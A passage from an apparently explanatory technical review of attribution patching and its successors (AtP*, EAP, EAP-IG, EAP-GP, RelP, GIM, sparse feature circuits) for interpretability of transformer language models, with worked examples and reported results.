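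Some of the specialisation comes from training. Li and colleagues also trained models on pairs of tasks, with BERT's own weights either frozen or updated. The gap between the two kinds of damage was on average 6.32 percentage points larger when the weights were updated.

### Choosing the replacement

Setting an attention head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including general processing that many tasks need. Nanda suggests that on an IOI prompt, this processing probably includes combining the tokens of multi-token names.

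Taking the replacement activation $a'$ from a counterfactual prompt keeps heads with the same activation on both prompts out of the ranking, because the factor $a' - a$ is zero for them even if the gradient is large. If the replacement is zero instead, the factor is $-a$, which is large in magnitude for any strongly active head.

Nanda also tried the zero version on the attention weights of GPT-2 small, which set how much information a head moves from one word to another. Multiplying each weight by its gradient estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero, and needs only one prompt. This method found many of the important IOI heads, but it also seemed to pick up connections involved in working out that the next word should be a name.

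### Choosing the metric

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term because the average gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss. Training does not bring the logit difference to a minimum or a maximum, so its gradient need not be zero.

Suppose that a model has only two possible answers and that $M$ is the logit of the right one minus the logit of the wrong one. The loss $L$ and its slope are then

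$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-M}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{M}}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

At GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, the fraction is about 0.028, so the gradient of the loss is 36 times smaller than the gradient of the logit difference. This doesn't change the ranking of nodes on a single prompt, because the same fraction multiplies every node's score. But when scores are averaged over prompts, using the loss gives the least weight to the prompts that the model answers most confidently. Mozer and Smolensky had run into the same problem with squared error.

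Using the loss also makes the estimated size of the effect less accurate. If a patch reverses the model's preference by moving $M$ from 3.56 to −3.56, and $M$ changes linearly along the way, the first-order estimate of the change in $M$ is exactly right, at −7.12. The loss rises by 3.56, but the first-order estimate of that rise is only 0.20.

KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones, does not work as the metric for this score. It is never negative and is zero for the unpatched model, so the unpatched model is at its minimum. Every gradient there is therefore zero, and so is every score, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

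Probability is also a poor metric because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, it exaggerates the effects of patching near a threshold and hides them elsewhere, whereas most of these effects are linear and additive in the logits.

The logit difference has a drawback too, because it requires choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one. Kramár and colleagues note that this choice may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible. They used the negative log probability of the right answer, although they expected the logit difference might suit the gradient estimate better.

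### Attribution patching

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022, after Chris Olah, who led interpretability work there, suggested gradient-based approximations. The method uses the first-order estimate to approximate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt. Each pair of prompts requires one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass from the clean run.

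Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of inserting counterfactual activations into the clean run. In his examples, Nanda instead estimates the effect of inserting clean activations into the counterfactual run, so the backward pass starts from the counterfactual run.

A node's score over many prompt pairs is the average of its scores on the individual pairs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each pair's score before averaging, as Molchanov and Michel had done for pruning.

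Because the estimate is linear, a head's score for a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each word position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads and a sum would count that part twice.

Nanda knew of other methods that used gradients to attribute a model's output to its parts, but of none that used them to approximate the small counterfactual changes made in patching. Kramár and colleagues later pointed to the pruning literature, crediting the Taylor expansion to Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda and listing Michel's head pruning as another use of a similar formula.

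### Where the estimate matched activation patching

To test the method, Nanda computed the exact and estimated effects for the IOI task in GPT-2 small and plotted them against each other.

| What Nanda patched | Agreement with activation patching |
|---|---|
| Outputs of individual heads | Good |
| Queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads | Good |
| Outputs of whole attention layers | Good |
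| Outputs of MLP layers after the first | Good |
| Output of the first MLP layer | Poor |
| The whole residual stream at one position | Poor |

A head's query and key vectors determine which words it attends to, and its value vectors are what it copies from those words.

A linear approximation works best when the change is small relative to the rest of the residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. One head's output hardly affects the stream's length before this rescaling. Patching the whole stream can turn it in a very different direction, and the approximation is then poor because the gradient assigns no effect to changes along the stream's current direction.

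Suppose the metric is a linear function of the rescaled stream and equals 3.56 on the clean prompt and −3.56 on the counterfactual. Suppose also that the two streams are equally long and at right angles. The exact effect of swapping them is −7.12, but the first-order estimate is −3.56, half the true size. This error can occur even at the very end of the network, where Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect.

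Nanda gives a different reason for the failure at the first MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, which later layers use to identify the token at each position. There are about 50,000 possible tokens and nothing meaningful between them, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change smoothly as one token's vector turns into another's.

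In one case, Nanda preferred the gradient-based estimate to the exact result of activation patching. Some heads in GPT-2 small are backups that take over when a head that copies the answer stops working, so patching the main head may change the output very little. The gradient is based on an infinitely small change, so it can give the main head a high score even when the full patch has almost no effect. This score is wrong as an estimate of activation patching, but it can point to a head that the model normally uses.

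This test covered one small model on one task, and Nanda judged the agreement from plots. Nanda described the project as incomplete and recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, for example by checking the highest-scoring nodes with activation patching. False negatives are the more serious error in this routine, because a node whose score is too low is never checked, while one whose score is too high only adds a forward pass before the check exposes the error. Kramár and colleagues adopted the routine, testing nodes in decreasing order of estimated effect.

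The poor results for the whole residual stream are a limited problem, because there are relatively few such large components and exact patching is often practical for them. The gradient saves the most time on heads and neurons, and Kramár and colleagues also expect it to be more accurate on small components than on whole layers.

### Scoring edges

A ranking of nodes does not show which nodes pass information to which. Nanda sketched a version of the method for edges, and Syed and colleagues turned it into edge attribution patching (EAP), a procedure for finding circuits.

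Patching the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ changes one term in the input $x_i$ to node $i$, by $a'_j - a_j$. The first-order estimate of the effect is

$$s_{j \to i} = (a'_j - a_j) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}.$$

Adding a small amount to one term of a sum has the same effect as adding it to the total, so the slope for each edge's own term in the input to node $i$ is the same $\partial M/\partial x_i$. One backward pass gives this gradient for every node, and each edge then needs only one more multiplication of two vectors. Attention heads have separate inputs for queries, keys and values, each with its own edges.

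As an example, let patching change a head's output by $(2, -1)$, and let two later nodes take that output as input. If the gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$ at the first node's input and $(-0.2, 0)$ at the second's, the two edges score

$$2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times (-0.2) - 1 \times 0 = -0.4.$$

The head's own score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, which is 0.1 if it has no other outgoing edges. A ranking of nodes might therefore miss this head, while a ranking of edges would put both of its edges near the top.

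Syed and colleagues build a circuit by averaging the absolute values of the scores over prompt pairs, then keeping the $k$ edges with the highest averages and the nodes they connect. This ranking can keep an edge that leads into a node with no remaining route to the output. Such an edge has no effect in the circuit.

The scores do not determine $k$ either. To draw their circuits, Syed and colleagues chose minimum scores of 0.077 for IOI, 0.244 for completing a Python function's documentation, and 0.009 for completing a range of years with a later year. When they evaluated the method, they reported results for every possible $k$.

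On IOI, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The scores of edges outside that circuit clustered tightly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.140 for edges inside it. Only six edges outside the circuit had an absolute score above 0.25. But most of the circuit's edges that come from heads in its early and middle stages also had scores near zero, so a strict cut-off would lose some of them.

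The signs of the largest scores fit what was already known about the heads. Edges from the heads that copy the right name to the output mostly had negative scores, meaning that patching them lowers the logit difference. Edges from heads that suppress the right name mostly had positive scores.

### Scoring features

Even a correct circuit of heads and neurons can be hard to understand, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used smaller and more readable nodes. They obtained them from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to write an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

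$$x = b + \sum_k f_k v_k + \varepsilon.$$

Each direction $v_k$ is called a feature, and $f_k$ is how strongly it is active. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture. By the chain rule, the first-order estimate for a feature is

$$(f'_k - f_k)\; v_k \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x}.$$

Marks and colleagues treat $\varepsilon$ as a node as well, so the scores still cover the whole activation.

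Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, for a total of more than 600,000 at every word position, of which about 1,900 are active at a time. The gradient estimate was accurate for most features, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also found problems. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded one threshold and every edge whose effect exceeded another.

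One test used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the model must choose between "is" and "are". Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness as

$$\frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{nothing})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that mean ablation has replaced every node, and "circuit" means that it has replaced every node outside the circuit. Averaged over four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes gave a faithfulness above one half. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500.

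This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. Some of the nodes are error terms $\varepsilon$, which are whole vectors that nobody can interpret, and removing those in the residual stream did severe damage. Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers out of the measurement. One hand-annotated circuit, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

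Marks and colleagues then used feature circuits to change a model's behaviour, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 features. They looked at the text that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero.

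The table gives accuracies in per cent on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
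| After removing 55 features and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Hardly any of the neurons were interpretable, so Marks and colleagues could not choose by hand which ones to remove. Instead, they used labels from the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, and removed those. SHIFT worked better than this, even though it used no such labels.

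The biographies were not paired with counterfactuals, so the replacement value was zero, and the metric was the classifier's loss. This makes the score the same as the pruning score, except that the gradient is averaged over several points. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, only the use of the high-scoring components is new, but here a person could examine each one and decide whether to keep it.

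The task may have been easy for this approach. Many features in the circuit detected gendered pronouns or names, and a later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, criticises the choice of dataset. An unwanted influence that is not tied to particular words could be harder to recognise. The method is also hard to apply to large models. It needs autoencoders for every attention layer, every MLP layer and the residual stream, and *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports significant problems scaling it beyond a 2-billion-parameter model.

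## When does the gradient estimate miss an important node?

Nanda had tested attribution patching (AtP) on only one small model and one task. In March 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic study of AtP, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found that AtP gives some important nodes very low scores because of saturation and cancellation. They proposed a fix for each problem and called the method with both fixes AtP*.

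### Saturation

Suppose a unit has activation $a = 2$ and the output is $y = \min(1, a)$. The output is 1 for every $a$ above 1, so the slope at 2 is zero, and the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the unit is also zero. But setting $a$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the same function, written as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to show that gradients can assign zero attribution to a network's only input. Mozer and Smolensky had encountered a related problem with squared error.

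In transformers, saturation mainly affects the queries and keys of attention heads. A head computes a score for each position it can attend to, by taking the dot product of its current query vector with that position's key vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight $p$ on that position depends on its score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

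$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - c)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = p\,(1 - p),$$

where $c$ depends on the other positions' scores. The slope is close to zero whenever the head attends almost entirely to this position or almost not at all.

For example, let $s - c$ be 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after the patch. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at the clean value is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.020, which is 44 times too small. The gradient can also overestimate the change. If the patch moves $s - c$ from 0 to −8, the gradient predicts a change of −2, although the weight can fall by at most 0.5.

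Kramár and colleagues compared exact and estimated rankings of nodes in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. Many queries and keys with large exact effects had low estimated effects. In many of these cases, the patch greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the low estimates.

Their repair computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the new estimate is

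$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k},$$

where $A_k$ is the clean attention weight on position $k$ and $A'_k$ is the weight that results from combining the counterfactual query with the clean keys. In the first example above, the change that enters the estimate is then −0.878 instead of −0.020. The rest of the network is still a linear approximation.

Keys are harder, because the queries at all later positions use the same key. Recomputing every attention weight for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But replacing one key changes only one score per query. The odds $p/(1-p)$ on that position are multiplied by $e^{\Delta s}$, where $\Delta s$ is the change in score, and the other weights all change by the same factor. With this shortcut, the time grows only with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries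 and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

### Cancellation

A node can affect the output directly, because the residual stream carries its activation to the final layer. It can also have an indirect effect through later heads and MLP layers whose outputs depend on it.

Suppose a node's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. The gradient is usually accurate for the direct effect because that route is almost linear, but it is less accurate for the indirect effect, whose routes pass through softmaxes and other nonlinear functions. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. If it understates the size by 10%, the estimated total is 1.9, which only moves the node up the ranking.

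The second repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value, so any route through the layer drops out of the estimate. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, a node's score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_\ell\right|.$$

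The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the example node is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. It matches the true effect only by luck, since the score would be 0.38 with 36 layers. Even 0.38 is almost four times the original estimate.

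GradDrop changes the estimate little for most nodes. Most effects do not depend on most layers, so most terms in GradDrop's average equal the ordinary estimate. The average can be much larger than that estimate only if different routes strongly cancel. GradDrop also gives some credit to nodes that have backups, because one of its passes blocks the layer that would compensate for the patch. However, because GradDrop averages absolute values, its score doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the metric.

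GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes per prompt pair, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. The forward passes stay the same.

The direct evidence for cancellation comes from a few neurons. Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two neurons fit the cancellation explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

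### Measuring the cost of a missed node

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each neuron at each word position as a node, and in separate experiments did the same with the query, key, value and output of each attention head. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next word. They measured each neuron's activation after its activation function. This makes no difference to exact patching, but it makes the later computation more linear and so the estimate more accurate.

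| Task | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | City: Barcelona, Country: | City: Beijing, Country: | 1 |
| IOI | When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to | … Ashley gave a drink to | 1 |
| Random text | A sentence about a festival | An unrelated sentence about rules | 1 |
| IOI with six names | Two names, one repeated | Three names | 120 |
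| "A" or "an" | An object that takes "a", such as a boat | An object that takes "an", such as an apple | 100 |

They judged each method by the cost of verified recall. This is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch nodes exactly, in decreasing order of estimated effect, until the $K$ nodes with the largest exact effects have all been patched. A perfect ranking would need $K$ patches. If one of the ten most important nodes is ranked 500th, finding all ten takes at least 500 patches, plus the passes used for the estimates.

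When nodes are tested in order of their estimated importance, each false positive wastes one pass per prompt pair. Reaching a false negative ranked millionth takes almost a million passes per pair, so in practice nobody finds it. If the budget is fixed, numerous false positives can also push important nodes past the last one tested.

AtP had four rivals, none of which uses gradients:

- The iterative method patches nodes one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, it first tries each node on a few of them and then concentrates on the most promising.
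- Subsampling patches random sets of nodes together. It estimates a node's effect as the average result for sets that include the node minus the average for sets that do not.
- The blocks method divides the nodes into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then searches the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside larger groups.

AtP found the most important nodes with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP* improved on AtP. Kramár and colleagues tuned the last three methods to minimise a summary of the same compute measure, while AtP has no settings to tune, so the comparison if anything favours the other methods. When the target was 90% of the top nodes instead of all of them, the results showed that the important nodes AtP* still missed were a small minority.

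AtP was only somewhat less effective on the random text, where nearly every word differs between the two prompts, so it does not seem to need a carefully matched counterfactual. Reversing the direction of patching mattered more. When Kramár and colleagues inserted clean activations into the counterfactual run on IOI, AtP* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

The two repairs were not equally useful everywhere. For attention nodes on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation usually depends on the particular pair. Their recommendations follow from this:

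| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and outputs of heads | AtP* | AtP with recomputed attention weights |
| Neurons | AtP* | Plain AtP |
| Whole layers | Exact patching, or blocks if that takes too long | Exact patching, or subsampling if that takes too long |

The AtP* paper leaves out GradDrop for edges, because routes that cancel each other often leave a node by different edges, which are scored separately, as with the head whose two edges scored 0.5 and −0.4. But saturation affects more of the model for edges, because an edge can lead into an MLP layer's activation function. The paper therefore recommends recomputing that function exactly, as well as the softmax.

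### Bounding the effect of the nodes that remain

AtP* can still miss important nodes, and patching every low-scoring node individually would use the computation that AtP* is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues instead use subsampling to estimate how large an effect a missed node could have. They set aside the highest-scoring nodes, for example the top 1,024, and patch random subsets of the others. Each run gives information about all the remaining nodes at once.

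Suppose the loss rises by 0.30 on average when a subset includes a neuron and by 0.28 when it does not. The other nodes are equally likely to be in either kind of subset, so the difference of 0.02 estimates the neuron's own effect. Chance differences between subsets add noise, which shrinks with more runs.

For a given threshold $\theta$, a statistical test then checks each remaining node to see whether the data rule out an effect of $\theta$ or more. If they rule it out for every node at 99% confidence, $\theta$ is an upper bound on the size of any missed effect at that confidence. The reported bound is the smallest $\theta$ that meets this condition.

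In one experiment on a single prompt pair, the top 1,024 nodes omitted one with a large effect, and the size of that effect was clear from the bound fairly early. In another experiment, on many pairs, no node with a large effect was missing, and the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew. The check is especially efficient with many pairs because each run can use a different pair. By comparison, exact patching of 1,024 nodes on all 120 IOI pairs takes 122,880 passes.

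The bound assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed and that the effects of nodes approximately add up. The ReLU example in the first section shows that the second assumption can fail. Interactions between nodes bias the estimate in proportion to the share of nodes patched at once, which was only 1% or 3% in these experiments. With many prompt pairs, the bound covers only average effects, so it can miss a node that responds to a single name.

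### Effect sizes, large components and other models

Kramár and colleagues evaluated the order of the nodes, not the accuracy of the estimated effects. They tested only Pythia models, and no component larger than an attention head.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured effect sizes in five model families. For the five components with the largest exact effects, it reports AtP's average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The error was between 15% and 22% on IOI in five models, and between 42% and 69% on factual prompts. Different counterfactuals may explain part of the gap. The IOI prompts exchanged names, while the factual prompts replaced one token with a random one, which may move activations further.

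Errors of this size can change which nodes a researcher finds. In GPT-2 small, AtP underestimated the effect of one head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4 on IOI. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by AtP, so a list of the top 20 heads by AtP would have left it out.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's response after the patched node, not to the nearest nonlinear function, and conclude that AtP* is an incomplete fix. In three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence against correcting a neuron's score from its activation function alone, but weaker evidence against AtP*, which uses GradDrop to deal with later layers and was not in their comparison.

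Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested AtP* on the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. They used either AtP or AtP* to choose which neurons to patch exactly and kept the AtP estimates for the rest. The table shows the total error as a percentage of the total exact effect.

| Method | IOI | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
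|---|---|---|---|
| AtP alone | 1.474 | 1.828 | 1.404 |
| AtP ranking, then exact patching | 1.292 | 1.725 | 0.909 |
| AtP* ranking, then exact patching | 1.286 | 1.721 | 0.898 |

AtP* made almost no difference and took longer. Recomputing attention weights doesn't change the estimates for neurons, so this tested only GradDrop. GradDrop is meant to fix large misses, and one or two of these would hardly affect an average over thousands of neurons. But the plain ranking already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so there was little to improve.

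Large components are a more serious problem. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared AtP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was only 0.006. A few very large errors can greatly lower a correlation of this kind, and some may come from the first MLP layer, where Nanda had already found poor agreement in GPT-2 small.

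Nanda had blamed layer normalisation for the estimate's errors on the residual stream, and suggested treating its scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. In the earlier example of two equally long streams at right angles, this would correct the estimate from −3.56 to the exact −7.12. Kramár and colleagues calculated, in a simplified model, that the change generally improves the estimate when the angle between the clean and counterfactual activations is more than 60 degrees, but often worsens it when the angle is smaller. Layer normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing all layer normalisation from GPT-2 small did not make AtP more accurate on the residual stream.

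The accuracy of AtP can also differ greatly between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared AtP with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, and the second value is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

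## How can the estimate be corrected without testing every node?

The first-order estimate goes wrong when the slope of the metric changes between the clean activation and its replacement. Researchers have tried averaging the slope over several points, taking it from a simplified model, adding a curvature term, and measuring some of the errors exactly. A correction is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than exact patching, which needs just one forward pass per node.

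### Averaging gradients along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients (IG) in 2017 as a way to divide a network's output among its inputs. Applied to a single activation, IG replaces the slope at the clean value with the average slope on the straight line from $a$ to $a'$:

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\big(a + t\,(a' - a)\big)\,dt.$$

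This estimate is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the earlier example, $y = \min(1, a)$ and $a$ moves from 2 to 0. The slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, which is the true effect. Using only the slope at the clean value gave an estimate of 0.

In practice, one averages the slope over a few points. In the earlier softmax example, the attention weight fell by 0.878, but the clean slope predicted a fall of only 0.020. The average of five slopes predicted a fall of 0.78.

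Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, used this idea to prune BERT. They scaled the attention weights of one layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, and multiplied each weight by its average gradient. For head $h$ with attention weights $A_h$, the scores are

$$A_h \odot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_h}\left(\tfrac{k}{20}A\right),$$

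where $A$ holds the weights of all the layer's heads, $F$ is the probability of the right label and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The head's importance is the largest of its scores, averaged over examples. Pruning by this importance worked about as well as pruning by Michel's first-order score. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on inference between sentences was about 60%, against about 40% for Michel's score. Integration may not be the reason, because Michel's score also sums over a head's entries instead of taking the largest, and uses the loss instead of the probability.

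Applying IG to one node at a time with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per node, which is more than exact patching takes. Zhang and Wang estimate that scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B this way would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoided this cost by moving all the nodes together. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the word embeddings $z$ of the clean prompt with the embeddings $z'$ of the counterfactual, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every node's input:

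$$s_{j\to i} = (a'_j - a_j)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}.$$

The same $m$ forward and backward passes are used to estimate the effect of every edge, and $m = 5$ was enough. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is not zero on the blends.

However, the formula is no longer exact, even with many points. Every node changes along the path, so an edge's average gradient also depends on changes elsewhere in the model. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were about as large as EAP's, and that its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. EAP-IG did better on the 50 or so most important edges, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks.

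The difference was greatest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. On IOI, both methods reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores exceeded 0.8.

Marks and colleagues used a form of IG that blends the activations of the nodes instead of the embeddings. Blending the activations in one layer changes the input to all later layers, so this form has to handle the layers one at a time, with $m$ passes for each. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so five points take 120 passes instead of 5. Hanna and colleagues found that the resulting circuits were about as faithful as their own.

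They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the counterfactual run. EAP-IG beat this only on subject-verb agreement. The 2017 paper recommended 20 to 300 points, but for paths that start from something like a black image. A clean prompt and its counterfactual are much more alike than a black image and a real input, which may be why so few points are enough here.

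### Choosing a different path

On IOI, the gradient is close to zero on the first and last fifth of the straight path, according to Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*. They regard these flat stretches as a source of error and choose a path that avoids them. Each step moves the activation $\gamma_j$ in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output $G$ closer to its output with the counterfactual activation:

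$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla\,\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a')\rVert^2.$$

EAP-GP then averages the gradients at these points and multiplies by $a' - a$, as before.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 2.5% of the edges kept, EAP's circuit had a faithfulness of 57%, EAP-IG's 62% and EAP-GP's 80%. EAP took 13 seconds, EAP-IG 50 and EAP-GP 233. On the task of completing a range of years, the paper's tables conflict. EAP-GP is 2.2 percentage points ahead of EAP-IG in one table and 0.5 points behind in another.

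The argument for avoiding flat stretches is doubtful if the goal is to estimate the effect of patching. In the example of $y = \min(1, a)$, the flat half of the path belongs in the average because the output does not change there. A path that skipped it would have an average slope of 1, giving an estimate of −2, twice the true effect. Each of EAP-GP's steps also has a length of 1, so the path may not end at the counterfactual activation. In some cases, faithfulness fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps, whereas integration along a fixed path becomes more accurate with more points. EAP-GP may choose better edges for a circuit, but its scores do not estimate the effect of patching each edge.

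### Changing the backward pass

RelP computes only one gradient, but it takes this gradient from a simplified copy of the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed it in 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the same method at about the same time. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, one factor of each non-linear step counts as a constant, fixed at its value on the clean prompt:

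| Step | Forward pass | Held constant in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \text{mean}(x^2)}$ | The square root |
| SiLU, an activation function | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | The attention weights $A_k$ |

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score is

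$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a},$$

which takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. The rule for normalisation is the change that Nanda had suggested.

Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant replaces the tangent with a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. SiLU has its minimum near $x = -1.28$, where its value is −0.28 and its slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient gives an estimated change of zero for setting $x$ to zero. With $\sigma(-1.28)$ held constant at 0.22, the estimate is $1.28 \times 0.22 = 0.28$, which is exactly the true change. The rule is not exact if $x$ is replaced with a nonzero value.

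Many current models also have MLP layers that multiply two activations together, and for these RelP halves the gradient of each factor. Suppose the factors are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. The ordinary gradient gives each factor a score of size 6, or 12 in total, although removing both lowers the product by only 6. With halved gradients, each score is 3 and the total is correct. But removing just one factor also lowers the product by 6, so the halved scores underestimate each factor's individual effect.

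Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP gave almost perfect faithfulness. RelP did better than IG in almost every comparison, although IG used ten backward passes. But RelP cannot score queries or keys, because those affect the output only through the attention weights, which the backward pass holds constant.

GIM, by Edin and colleagues, instead changes the backward pass through the softmax. When one attention weight falls, the others rise. If the positions that gain weight carry similar information, they partly make up for the loss, so the gradient for the position that lost weight is small. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation.

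Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, measured against the five heads with the largest effects under exact patching. But exact patching includes the compensation that GIM is designed to remove, so it is a poor standard for GIM. The backup heads that Nanda described cause the same problem.

### Adding the second-order term

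Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change in a node's activation. Zhang and Wang split the exact effect into three parts:

$$M(a') - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + R, \qquad |R| \le \frac{L\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

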